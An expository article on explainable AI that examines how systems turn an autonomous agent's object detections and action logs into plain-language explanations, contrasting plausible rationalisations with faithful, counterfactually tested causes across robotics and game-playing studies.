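# Explaining an Autonomous Agent's Actions in Plain Language from the Objects It Detects

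## What does it take to explain an action by what the agent saw?

Explaining an autonomous agent's actions in plain language is a problem in explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. An autonomous agent, such as a warehouse robot, a program that plays a video game or a self-driving car, repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Many agents choose their actions with a neural network, and a self-driving car's passenger can't tell from the numbers inside the network why the car braked. The objects around the agent and the actions it took are easy to record and read. One group of methods turns these records into a sentence that gives a reason for the action, usually with a language model. Producing the sentence is easier than checking whether it gives the real reason, because the records often lack the evidence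 needed to check.

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The *state* is the agent's situation, described by features such as positions and speeds. The agent often receives only part of that information, called an *observation*. The *policy* is the function that maps what the agent observes to what it does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses $\pi(s)=a$ for a policy that always gives the same action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi(a|s)$ for one that picks among actions with certain probabilities. A *detection* is an object that a vision model finds in an image, with a label, a position and usually a confidence score. The *action record* is the time-stamped log of what the agent did. The same terms apply to agents that learned without rewards, for instance by copying human drivers.

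### One event, three sentences

Suppose a warehouse robot is travelling down an aisle at 1.5 metres per second. Its vision model finds three objects, and over the next two seconds the robot slows and turns left. The detections and the action record together make a short log:

| Time | Type | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:42:07 | Detection | Person, confidence 0.94, 6 m ahead, right side of the aisle |
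| 10:42:07 | Detection | Pallet, confidence 0.88, 4 m ahead, middle of the aisle |
| 10:42:07 | Detection | Sign, confidence 0.71, 8 m ahead, left wall |
| 10:42:08 | Action | Slow to 0.6 m/s |
| 10:42:09 | Action | Turn 20 degrees left |

A *description* of the event might read, "The robot slowed down and turned left with a person, a pallet and a sign ahead of it." Anyone with the log can check each detail against it, and the description is correct if the log is.

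A *rationalisation* is a reason that a person or a program composes from the situation and the action, without access to how the policy chose. An example is "The robot slowed down and turned left to keep clear of the person." Writing this takes only the log and some general knowledge about robots and people. It is a sensible guess, and probably what a shift supervisor would say.

A *faithful explanation* names what actually produced the action, and finding it requires examining the policy. Suppose the engineers kept the camera image and run the policy again on edited copies. When they paint out the person, the robot still slows and turns left, so the person made no difference. When they paint out the pallet, it drives straight on at full speed. When they paint out the sign, it slows but passes the pallet on the right. Each edited copy is a *counterfactual*, a changed version of the situation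 that helps to show whether the action would have changed too. The engineers can now write: "The robot slowed down because of the pallet, and it passed on the left because of the sign."

The log alone cannot show whether the robot responded to the person. A second robot, whose policy brakes and swerves for people but does not respond to pallets or signs, would have left exactly the same log in this aisle. Let $s$ be the scene that occurred and $s'$ the same scene without the person. The two policies agree on $s$, $\pi_1(s)=\pi_2(s)$, but differ on $s'$, $\pi_1(s')\neq\pi_2(s')$. The sentence about the person is false of the original robot and true of the second, but because the log holds only $s$, neither a more careful reader nor a better language model could tell the two robots apart from it. A rationalisation may happen to be true, but nothing in the log would show that it is.

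*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes this practical problem in a simulated search-and-rescue task. An engineer agent moves east through a grid of rooms. The move is equally consistent with a policy of clearing rubble as soon as the agent finds it and a policy of exploring all the rooms first. Given only the situation and the task, the language model GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent was clearing rubble, so its explanation was wrong when the agent was exploring.

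The data used to train explanation systems has the same problem. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) splits each sentence about driving into a description ("vehicle slows down") and an explanation ("because it is approaching an intersection and the light is red"). It also distinguishes rationalisations from what it calls introspective explanations, which draw on the internal state of the system that controls the car. To collect examples, Kim and colleagues showed dashcam videos of human drivers to online workers, who were asked to act as driving instructors and type what the driver did and why in separate boxes. The dataset covers 6,984 videos and more than 26,000 actions. But the workers had no access to the drivers' thoughts, let alone to a neural network's computations, so a system that closely matches their reasons has learned what an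 onlooker would say. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these "ground truth" reasons are often rationalisations themselves.

### Convincing and correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard definitions. An explanation is *plausible* to the degree that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper is about language-processing systems, but the distinction applies unchanged to robots, and by these definitions the sentence about the person in the aisle is plausible but unfaithful.

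There are good reasons to expect that combination often. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) introduced "AI rationalization", a technique that deliberately explains an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game about crossing a busy road and a river, and used the recordings to build training data for a network that translates game situations and moves into sentences. They then asked people to rank three robots that played identically. One gave rationalisations, one only declared its move ("I will move right"), and one printed numerical values. People found the rationalisations the most satisfying. Since the robots played identically, people were responding to the manner of the explanation, and Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that a rationalisation need not reflect the true decision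 process.

Explanations that cite a purpose are similarly appealing. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), people wrote explanations of short driving clips and others rated them. Raters were more satisfied with explanations that answered a question about the car's purpose than with those that answered a counterfactual question, whether the driver was a human or a machine. This is a problem because the evidence for a cause comes from counterfactuals. People are likely to prefer "to keep clear of the person" to "because of the pallet", regardless of which is true. Language models probably add to the problem. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their training favours explanations that sound right over explanations that are faithful.

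Asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that raters who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust highlighted words over highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

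An explanation short enough to read can't be perfectly faithful, because it leaves out most of what the policy computed. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want a graded measure of faithfulness, so that users can judge when an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose. Researchers have not yet agreed on one. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rely on stand-in tests that make different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary by task or model.

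### Why a longer log does not settle the cause

One might hope to escape the problem by collecting more data. Suppose a year of records shows that the warehouse robot slows in nine out of ten cases when a person is in view. That looks like a discovery about people. But people in this warehouse mostly stand next to pallets, because their job is to unload them, and a robot that responds only to pallets would produce the same figure. The log gives an estimate of

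$$P(\text{slow} \mid \text{person in view}),$$

the probability of slowing when a person happens to be there. The causal question compares

$$P(\text{slow} \mid do(\text{person present})) \quad\text{with}\quad P(\text{slow} \mid do(\text{person absent})),$$

where *do* means that someone adds or removes the person and leaves the rest of the scene alone. If the person and the pallet nearly always appear together, the first quantity reveals very little about the other two.

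In the video game Pong, an agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that their agents were largely following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The game's programmers had made the opponent track the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle correlate at above 99 per cent. When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent but let it go on playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to influence a decision, had not revealed the problem because they marked the ball and both paddles as relevant. The explanation "The paddle moved up because the ball was rising" would have fitted nearly every frame of the log but named the wrong object as the reason for the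 move.

Describing the scene as a list of named objects makes an explanation easier to read, but it doesn't make the explanation causally correct, because misleading correlations remain. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) point out that in Pong, the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle are just as correlated in a list of objects as they are in the pixels. In the tests in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), agents that worked from objects coped better when the look of a game changed, but they still relied on shortcuts that failed when its dynamics changed.

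Proof that an agent registered an object does not establish that the object drove its action. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, studied four policies that take a written instruction and camera images and then move a robot arm. With the ordinary instructions, all four succeed in more than 92 per cent of trials on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks. But when the researchers kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object within reach, the robot still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of simulated trials. Success with the ordinary instructions therefore does not show that the robot picked up an object because the instruction named it. Robot training data often pairs a scene with a single task, so a policy can do well by recognising the scene. The researchers could also read the newly named object out of the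 networks' internal activity with high accuracy, but that information rarely determined which object the arm went for.

A successful intervention would prove that an agent acted because of what it saw. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give the example of a car that changes lanes around a fallen tree. If the tree is the real reason, the car must keep straight on when someone removes the tree from the image. They apply the same standard to driving models that write out their reasons before acting, because those reasons can also fail to match the action.

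### One decision or the whole policy

"The robot slowed down because of the pallet" explains one decision. "The robot slows down for any pallet within five metres in its path" is a *behavioural rule*, which states that the agent tends to take a given action under a given condition. Such a rule helps to explain the policy as a whole. One event in one aisle is weak evidence for a rule about all aisles, and a rule that holds nine times in ten may not be why the robot slowed down at 10:42.

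Saulières uses this distinction to sort more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, counting 176 that explain a policy, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Researchers make a whole policy understandable either by building one that people can read from the start, such as a set of if-then rules, or by training a *surrogate model*, a simple, readable model that imitates the opaque policy.

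Explaining an action by the objects in view is a form of what Saulières calls feature importance, a group of methods that explain single actions by finding the parts of the state that led to the choice. Most of these methods produce a picture, and the viewer still has to put the reason into words. In one example from Ms Pac-Man, the method shades each object by its weight in the decision to move right, which highlights Ms Pac-Man and the pills on the path to the right. Other methods justify an action by what the agent expects to follow from it, such as a reward or a future state. A method that can only cite objects will miss reasons like "It turned left because that way is quicker", which may be a good explanation even though it mentions no detected object.

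The survey covers papers up to 2024. Of the 238 works in it that fall directly within the field, only 55 tested their explanations on users.

### From detections to a checked sentence

Methods that explain actions through objects use very different techniques, but most of the work falls into five steps, each of which can fail in its own way.

1. Detect the objects. The vision model can miss an object, mislabel it or report one that is not there.
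2. Select the objects that matter. A selection by what looks important to people can drop the real cause.
3. Link them to the action. Co-occurrence can pass for cause.
4. Write the sentence. A language model can hallucinate, which means that it adds a statement its input does not support.
5. Check the sentence. The check can end up measuring how convincing the sentence is.

Detection deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. In many systems the detector is a separate model, and the policy works from raw pixels and never receives an entry like "pallet, 0.88". If the policy responded to a shadow or a shiny patch of floor, and the detector has no label for either, the later steps can only choose among wrong answers. An agent may also perform well despite detection errors that would make an explanation wrong. Delfosse and colleagues made their simulated detector miss 5 per cent of objects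 and blurred the positions of the rest, and neural-network agents still learned to play about as well in all but one of the games. But an explanation of a single frame cannot make up for the detector missing the ball in that frame.

A system that gives the log to a language model and asks for a reason has skipped the link in step 3, so its output is a rationalisation, however well it reads. Readers can't be relied on to catch the errors. When Zhang and colleagues asked 29 people to mark false or illogical statements in explanations of the search-and-rescue agents, the marks were not significantly related to where the hallucinations were.

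## How does a language model turn a log of detections and actions into an account?

A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 400 during a 40-second errand, and the detector lists the objects in each. Before a language model can write about the errand, another program has to cut these records down to a page or two of text, sometimes with a few pictures. The model can only guess at anything that program leaves out.

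### A short log, step by step

Suppose the warehouse robot now has an arm, and its task is to carry a box from a shelf to the packing table. Its plan has three subgoals: pick up the box, drive to the table, and put the box on it. The robot reaches the table without the box. Four moments from its records look like this:

| Time | Detections | Robot's own readings |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05:02 | Box 0.93, at the gripper; person 0.90, 5 m ahead | Driving at 1.2 m/s, gripper closed |
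| 14:05:09 | Box 0.91, at the gripper; person 0.92, 2 m ahead | Braking hard, gripper closed |
| 14:05:10 | Box 0.64, on the floor; person 0.93, 2 m ahead | Stopped, gripper closed |
| 14:05:31 | Table 0.95, 0.5 m ahead | Gripper opens |

The program first samples the frames. Taking one frame every ten seconds from 14:05:00 would include the box on the floor but miss the braking just before it, so most systems choose frames in which something changes.

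The detector handles each image separately, so it does not link the box in the gripper with the box on the floor. A tracker compares positions and appearance between frames and gives both detections the same name, box_1. The program then turns coordinates into spatial relations, such as "box_1 is inside the gripper" and "box_1 is on the floor". It groups neighbouring frames into events, such as "14:05:09 to 14:05:10: the robot brakes to a stop, and box_1 goes from the gripper to the floor."

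Last, the language model compares the events with the plan. The robot achieved the first subgoal, since box_1 was in the gripper when that subgoal ended. It did not achieve the third, since the gripper was empty, so the model goes back to the moment in the log when the box left the gripper.

Given this text, a language model might write, "The robot couldn't put the box on the table because it had dropped it at 14:05:10, when it braked hard for a person." The log directly supports the drop and its time. It also gives decent support for braking as the cause, since the two happened together and hard braking can shake things loose. But "for a person" is a claim about the policy, and the only evidence for it is that a person was there. The sentence reads smoothly, so a reader can't tell which of its claims are well supported.

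### Asking why a task failed

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) introduced a system of the same name that works much like this. The system summarises a robot's records in three layers, and later researchers often use it as a baseline.

The bottom layer turns each frame into a *scene graph*, a network whose nodes are objects and whose links are spatial relations. The relations follow fixed rules. If two objects are in contact, one is "inside" the other when more than half of its measured points lie within the other's outline. If they are 5 to 40 centimetres apart, the relation depends on the direction from one to the other. The graph includes only objects named in the plan and objects spatially related to them. The system also matches sounds to a list of labels, such as "something drops".

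The middle layer is a series of captions. REFLECT writes one whenever the scene graph changes, a sound starts or stops, or a subgoal ends. The top layer keeps only the observations at the end of each subgoal.

The language model, GPT-4, receives the top layer first and answers yes or no to whether the robot achieved each subgoal. At the first "no", it receives the captions up to that time and explains what went wrong. If every answer is "yes" but the task still failed, it receives the plan and the final state of the scene and looks for a mistake in the plan. In one example, the task is to boil water, and the check fails at "put pot on fourth stove burner" because the gripper is empty. The captions note the sound of something dropping at 00:36, so GPT-4 attributes the failure to the robot dropping the pot eight seconds before the failed check.

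To test the system, Liu and colleagues built RoboFail, a set of 100 failures in a household simulator and 30 in a real toy kitchen. They caused the simulated failures deliberately, so they knew the correct explanation for each. The table gives the percentage of explanations that people judged correct and informative, with separate figures for execution failures, such as dropping a pot, and planning failures, such as turning on the wrong burner.

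| Version | Simulated, execution | Simulated, planning | Real, execution | Real, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.4 | 84.2 | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| No subgoal check first | 46.5 | 61.4 | 43.8 | 71.4 |
| Top layer only | 76.7 | 71.9 | 56.3 | 71.4 |
| Language model writes the summary | 55.8 | 57.9 | 37.5 | 64.3 |
| No sound | – | – | 50.0 | 78.6 |
| Ordinary image captions | – | – | 6.25 | 35.7 |

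The organisation of the log clearly affects the account. When the language model condensed the records itself, it tended to leave out the decisive detail. One summary recorded that the robot had failed to pick up an egg, but not that the fridge was closed. Ordinary captions did worst, because a caption like "a robot is holding a bowl in a kitchen" contains almost nothing about the task.

The simulated scores are inflated, though, because the simulator supplied perfect detections. The real-world scores are based on few cases, with percentages that correspond to 11 of 16 execution failures and 11 of 14 planning failures.

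A planner that received REFLECT's explanations repaired 79.1 per cent of the simulated execution failures, compared with 41.9 per cent without them. However, explaining why a task failed is different from explaining why an agent acted as it did. In the toy kitchen, a person steered the robot arm by remote control to imitate a robot's policy, so there was no policy to explain. REFLECT can correctly report that the pot fell without any information about how a policy chooses its actions.

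### Which moments get through

A brief failure is easy to lose in sampling. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, measured how easily. Their system, RONAR, narrates a home robot's work as it happens. It adds up the motion in the camera image, $m_k$, and the motion of the robot's base and joints, $q_k$, and keeps frame $i$ when the total since the last kept frame $c$ passes a threshold $\theta$:

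$$\sum_{k=c}^{i}(m_k+q_k)>\theta.$$

Both quantities are measured in standard deviations above the task's average, and below-average motion adds nothing. RONAR also keeps a frame whenever the robot moves to a new step of its plan.

With the researchers' chosen threshold of 80, this cut an average run from about 1,018 frames to 30, but a kept frame fell within 1.5 seconds of the failure in only 62 per cent of cases. Lowering the threshold to 5 raised that to 74 per cent but kept about 250 frames. Keeping frames only when the plan step changed achieved 57 per cent with 12 frames, so most of the successes came from plan changes rather than camera images. If the kept frames miss a failure, a later one may still show its result, such as a cup on the floor, but the language model then has to infer how the cup got there.

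RONAR summarises the surroundings, the robot's body and the plan separately for each kept frame. For example, it describes a wrist at 19.23 per cent of its full extension as "My arm is mostly retracted and not moving much." GPT-4o then uses these summaries and the narration so far to write the next part of the account, at one of three levels of detail for different users. Wang and colleagues tested RONAR on 70 recorded runs of household tasks with 76 failures. They report that it explained failures around 11 per cent better than REFLECT, which had to run without sound because the robot had no microphone. The full system also explained failures 19 per cent better than a version with only the camera. A list of detected objects often lacks the information needed for a correct explanation.

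Twenty-four participants gave RONAR's narrations an average of 4.50 out of 5 for overall quality, against 2.81 for REFLECT's. They rated how natural, informative and coherent the text was, not whether it was true. A second test with the same people is better evidence of usefulness, because they located and explained failures faster with the narration than with raw video.

More recent systems give the language model pictures as well as text. *KITE* (Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub, 2026) selects up to eight frames with the most motion, detects at most five objects in each, and draws a simple map of the scene from above. A rule then estimates whether the gripper has gained or lost contact with an object between frames. It records a gain if their outlines overlap more and their centres move closer. All this goes to a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images.

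On RoboFAC, a collection of questions about robot failures, this preparation helped the model Qwen2.5-VL much more in simulation than on real recordings. In simulation, detection of failures rose from 52 to 88 per cent, and the model identified the right kind of failure in 44 per cent of cases, up from 26. On real recordings, detection rose from 83 to 84 per cent and correct identification from 38 to 43. Even with the evidence laid out, the model misidentified more than half of the failures, though extra training on the benchmark raised correct identification on real recordings to 58 per cent.

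Current models are stronger than GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL and will probably interpret the same evidence better, but they can't detect a failure in frames the sampler discarded. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that selecting frames by motion can miss failures that are very brief or involve little movement.

### When the robot's software explains itself

An explanation is more likely to be faithful when the log records decisions as well as objects and movements. Many robots run separate programs for planning, navigation and speech, which write messages as they work. The usual framework is the Robot Operating System, or ROS. *ROS Help Desk* (2025), which describes a chat system for diagnosing robot errors, cites an estimate that 55 per cent of commercial robots shipped in 2024 contained at least one ROS package. A tool that interprets ROS messages could therefore be useful for many robots.

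In *Explaining Autonomy*, Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024) used *retrieval-augmented generation* to handle the volume of messages. Their system converts each message and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then passes the messages closest to the question to a language model, which writes the answer. They tried the system on a navigation test from a European robotics competition and asked technical users to rate the explanations.

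Text messages could suggest that something had blocked the robot but not what it was. *Enhancing Robot Explanation Capabilities through Vision-Language Models* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, addressed this by adding image descriptions to the log. When the planned path suddenly grew longer, a vision-language model described what the camera showed at that moment. In a simulated hospital, a person's arm blocked the robot, which then took a longer route. The system's answer mentioned a person's hand with blue and white stripes that "likely contributed" to the navigation system perceiving an obstacle.

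The word "likely" is appropriate because the only link between the hand and the detour was that they occurred together. But this was a single trial, and the researchers told the system to pay attention to the camera logs and asked what type of obstacle the robot had met. According to Ecosyste.ms' *explainable_ros* page, a later version of the software describes the camera image every five seconds instead, so a description may not match the scene at the time of the decision.

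*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how often such accounts are wrong. The researchers put a home-assistance robot into 20 situations with a known cause, for instance by plugging it into its charger so that it couldn't drive. They varied the instructions and the questions to get 180 explanations from each of three methods. Three of the researchers then marked the explanations without knowing which method produced them.

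| Method | Names the true cause | Contains a false statement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language model reads all the logs | 73% | 28% | 7.9 s |
| A specialised explainer for every module, then a combined answer | 92% | 32% | 10.1 s |
| Only the explainer for the relevant module | 97% | 7% | 1.7 s |

The first row follows the approach of Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues, using phi4, a language model small enough to run on a home computer. More context made the results worse. The method in the second row included the right explainer every time, but nearly a third of its answers contained something false. Using only the relevant explainer worked well partly because this method did not always depend on a language model's judgement. For the robot's skill of asking people for help, it used a causal model, and the language model only improved the wording.

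An answer such as "I couldn't navigate because the robot is charging" can be strictly faithful, because the robot's software disables navigation during charging and logs that state. A single neural network that maps camera images to motor commands doesn't log such states, so finding out which objects affected its actions requires separate tests on the network.

### A prompt that asks for plausible text

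The language model's freedom to fill gaps is usually implicit, but in *From Vision To Language through Graph of Events in Space and Time* (Masala and Leordeanu, 2025), the instructions include it explicitly. The system describes videos of people using a graph whose nodes are events and whose links are relations such as "next" or "at the same time". It is a good test case for robot explanations because its pipeline is very similar and its steps can be inspected.

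Vision models detect actions and objects and estimate distances. The program then drops any action that has a confidence below 0.75 or appears in fewer than five of eleven neighbouring frames. When the tracker loses a person and gives them a new identity, the program compares the colours of their clothes to merge the two identities. It then lists every object close enough to the person to be involved in the action, and writes out the whole graph in stilted sentences that Masala and Leordeanu call "proto-language".

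These lists are long. In a classroom example, a person "carries or holds" something, and the candidates include a paper, a laptop, a backpack, a book, a chair and the floor. The language model's prompt requires that the text "should be plausible and should not contain unrealistic information". The model may pick the most probable object from the list, pick none, or add an object that is not on the list but fits the context better. It may also change or delete an action.

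The final text for the classroom reads naturally, with one person holding a book and another closing a door. But the candidates for the second person's "closing" were a floor, a wall, a book and a door, so that person might have closed the book instead. "Door" is the more common object for that verb, and the proto-language contains no better reason for choosing it.

A careful guess about an object $o$, given an image and an action $a$, would combine two things:

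$$P(o\mid \text{image},a)\;\propto\;P(\text{image}\mid o)\,P(o\mid a).$$

The first factor is how well the image fits the object, and the second is how often that object goes with that action. The proto-language in the example omits the detector's confidence and how long each object was nearby, so the first factor is only whether the object is on the list. The model may also add objects, so even the list doesn't limit its choice, which then depends mostly on the second factor, general knowledge about people and doors. Masala and Leordeanu mention alternatives that would stay closer to the evidence, such as choosing the object nearest to the person or the one that stayed close for the most frames.

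Their choice is defensible because detectors make many mistakes that common sense can correct, such as reporting that a person is carrying a floor. In ordinary scenes the likeliest object is usually the right one. Masala and Leordeanu also report that people preferred their system's descriptions to those of the published models they compared. But people tend to ask for an explanation when a robot does something odd, and the method is weakest there because the likeliest story is wrong. If the warehouse robot stopped for a loose sheet of plastic with a worker nearby, a prompt like this one would push the model towards naming the worker as the reason.

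### Where errors enter

Deliberate filters leave objects out, as do weak detectors. REFLECT's filter would drop the person from the warehouse log, since the plan mentions only a box and a table and the person was two metres from the robot. RONAR ignores objects beyond a set distance. Such filters keep the text short, but they exclude objects as irrelevant before anyone has examined the policy.

Wrong labels and relations are harder to notice once they are in words. *REFLECT*'s caption format leaves out confidence scores, so a detection at 0.51 reads the same as one at 0.99. KITE, by contrast, draws less certain objects as smaller circles on its map. *Guardian* (2025), which trains a vision-language model to detect robot failures, describes a case in which the model recognised that a pot had reached the right-hand burner but not that it was above the burner instead of below it. An example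 summary in RONAR's appendix places two chairs "above the robot", and the sofa and a chair each to the left of the other. A person would notice that contradiction in the summary, but probably not in a fluent paragraph written from it.

Some causes are never logged. The warehouse robot may have dropped the box because a rubber pad on its gripper had worn smooth, which no camera or sensor recorded. Liu and colleagues say their system handles failures of low-level control less well because its summary holds only objects, states and spatial relations. The language model could still attribute the drop to the braking because of when the robot braked. Checking that explanation would require another measurement, such as the force on the gripper's fingers.

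A language model may also give a false reason. In an example from Love and colleagues, the robot failed to bring coffee because it was charging. The combined method correctly named the charger, but wrongly added that the robot's plan had been faulty because it skipped the trip to the kitchen. The explainer for the planner had received a question about a failure and produced a planning error to account for it. In another trial, an explainer with no relevant evidence replied that it did not have enough information. The researchers counted this as a mistake because the system had sent the question to the wrong explainer, although the reply was right for that explainer.

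One way to limit what a language model invents is to let it choose only the wording. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) uses an ontology, a formal set of concepts and the relations allowed between them, to keep the explanation logically consistent, and a language model to make it fluent. Consistency rules out contradictions like the one about the sofa, but it doesn't establish whether the robot braked for the person or the plastic, since both explanations are consistent.

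### An expert's account as an alternative

Before large language models, researchers needed another source for the reasons behind an agent's actions. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes MIRIAM, a chat interface that lets an operator question a remote vehicle, such as an underwater robot, during a mission. To get the reasons, the researchers had an expert watch recordings of missions and explain aloud what the vehicle was doing and why. They then turned these explanations into a decision tree, a branching set of conditions that lead to reasons.

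When an operator asks why the vehicle is surfacing, the program checks the tree against the mission's current status and history. It finds every reason that fits, with a probability for each, and puts them into ready-made sentences. The wording changes at probabilities of 80 and 40 per cent, so the operator can tell a near-certain reason from a possible one. If the operator asks again when more information is available, the program may give a single confident reason instead of several tentative ones.

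The expert's reasons are still rationalisations, because they come from watching the vehicle and not from examining its software. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the method works with any control system, including a neural network. Unlike a language model, the tree can only give reasons that the expert put there, so another expert can read them all before the mission and correct the bad ones. But it can't usefully explain the vehicle's behaviour when the vehicle does something the expert never saw.

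MIRIAM also offers several possible reasons, where most later systems give one. This is more accurate when the log is ambiguous, but operators may not welcome it. Informal feedback suggested that words like "probable" might reduce users' confidence in the system and be unsuitable in high-risk situations, though the researchers had not yet run a formal user study.

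## How can one tell which detected objects influenced an action?

The engineers in the warehouse example learned which objects mattered by painting them out one at a time. Several early experiments of this kind used video games, where researchers can stop at any frame and the objects are few and easy to recognise.

### Erase one object and run the policy again

*Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sycara and Iyer, 2018) introduced *object saliency maps*, which shade each object in a frame by its influence on the chosen action. The agents played games such as Ms Pac-Man using a network that estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for every action, which is the total reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

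The method has four steps:

1. Find the objects in the frame.
2. Paint over one of them with the background colour, which gives an edited frame $s_o$.
3. Run the network on the edited frame and note the new value of the action it originally chose.
4. Subtract the new value from the old one:

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a).$$

The object raised the action's value if $w$ is positive and lowered it if $w$ is negative. Li and colleagues call these "good" and "bad" objects. The program then restores the object and repeats the steps for the next one, so the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of objects.

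Suppose Ms Pac-Man is at a junction where she can go left or right. There is a dot to the right, a ghost to the left, and a cherry across the maze that is equally far by either route. The network might give these values:

| Frame | Value of right | Value of left | $w$ for right | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing erased | 50 | 42 | – | Right |
| Dot erased | 44 | 42 | +6 | Right |
| Ghost erased | 52 | 60 | −2 | Left |
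| Cherry erased | 30 | 22 | +20 | Right |

The cherry has by far the largest score, so a system that names the top object would write, "She went right because of the cherry." But she would go right without the cherry too, since it adds 20 to the value of both actions. The ghost is the only object whose removal changes her move, yet it has the smallest score. This happens because the formula measures how much each object affects the value of going right. To explain why she went right instead of left, one can measure how much each object changes the gap between the two actions' values. This change is 16 for the ghost, 6 for the dot and 0 for the cherry.

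The maps can still expose a mistake. Li and colleagues found that two networks chose the same action in 98 per cent of 1,000 Ms Pac-Man frames. In one frame where they disagreed, a ghost was just to the left of Ms Pac-Man, and one network moved left. Its map highlighted a dot beyond the ghost but not the ghost, which suggests that the ghost had little effect on the decision.

### When two objects are each enough

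Erasing one object at a time fails when another object would have produced the same action. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a self-driving car waiting to turn left at a T-junction while two other cars approach. If either car is erased, the self-driving car still waits for the other, so both score zero even though they are the reason it waits.

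To solve this, they start with an empty road, add one object at a time, and measure how far each one moves the car's planned positions over the next five seconds, on average. In a simulated example, a vehicle about to turn across the car's path shifted the plan by 6.1 metres, while a vehicle that stopped to give way did not shift it. At the T-junction, each approaching car would now count as an influence, because either one alone is enough to make the self-driving car wait.

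But adding objects one at a time misses those that matter only in combination. Suppose a car stays behind a slow lorry because another vehicle blocks the next lane. On an otherwise empty road, the vehicle in the next lane would not change the car's action, so it would score zero. Removing it from the full scene would reveal its influence, because the car would then overtake.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, combine the two approaches by averaging an object's effect over every order in which one could add the objects. Let $v$ be the probability that the car waits, given the objects present. With two objects, the first one's share is

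$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of adding object 1 to an empty scene, and the second is the effect of removing it from the full scene. At the T-junction this gives $\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac12$, so each car gets half the credit.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses Shapley values to compare two agents that turn right at the same road sign. Agent A follows the direction on the sign and chooses at random if the direction is hidden. Agent B turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance of 10 miles. Hiding one feature at a time would suggest that neither affected agent B's action. Agent B's Shapley values are a quarter for each feature, while agent A's are a half for the direction and zero for the distance.

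The drawback is that an exact calculation is slow, because it must test every combination of objects. Lusvarghi and colleagues say a car may detect 30 objects with its own sensors, which gives more than a billion combinations. Autoware, the open-source driving software they tested, takes about 160 milliseconds to plan a single trajectory, so even adding 30 objects one by one and replanning after each would take nearly five seconds. They therefore trained a small model to predict each object's influence in under a millisecond. It explained 79 per cent of the variation at the one junction they studied, but its predictions are weaker evidence than testing the scene itself.

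### A saliency map as a hypothesis

Painting out an object can produce an image that the game would never show, so the network's response may reveal little about how it acts in ordinary play. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) therefore changed the game's state and used the game to render the new image.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the on-screen score as strongly as the player's figure, possibly because the agent had memorised which move to make at each score. Atrey and colleagues fixed the displayed score, randomised it, reset it at intervals or made it count down. The agent then earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the change, so the displayed score did affect how it played. But the maps looked much the same throughout, and changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward. The maps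 were useful for identifying the score as something to investigate, but not for determining how it affected the agent's play.

Atrey and colleagues found almost no relationship between how salient enemies in Amidar were and how close they were to the player, even when the researchers moved the enemies themselves. Enemies had seemed to become more salient as they approached, which would suggest that the agent had learned to avoid them. The researchers also collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that earlier papers had based on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three of them in those papers.

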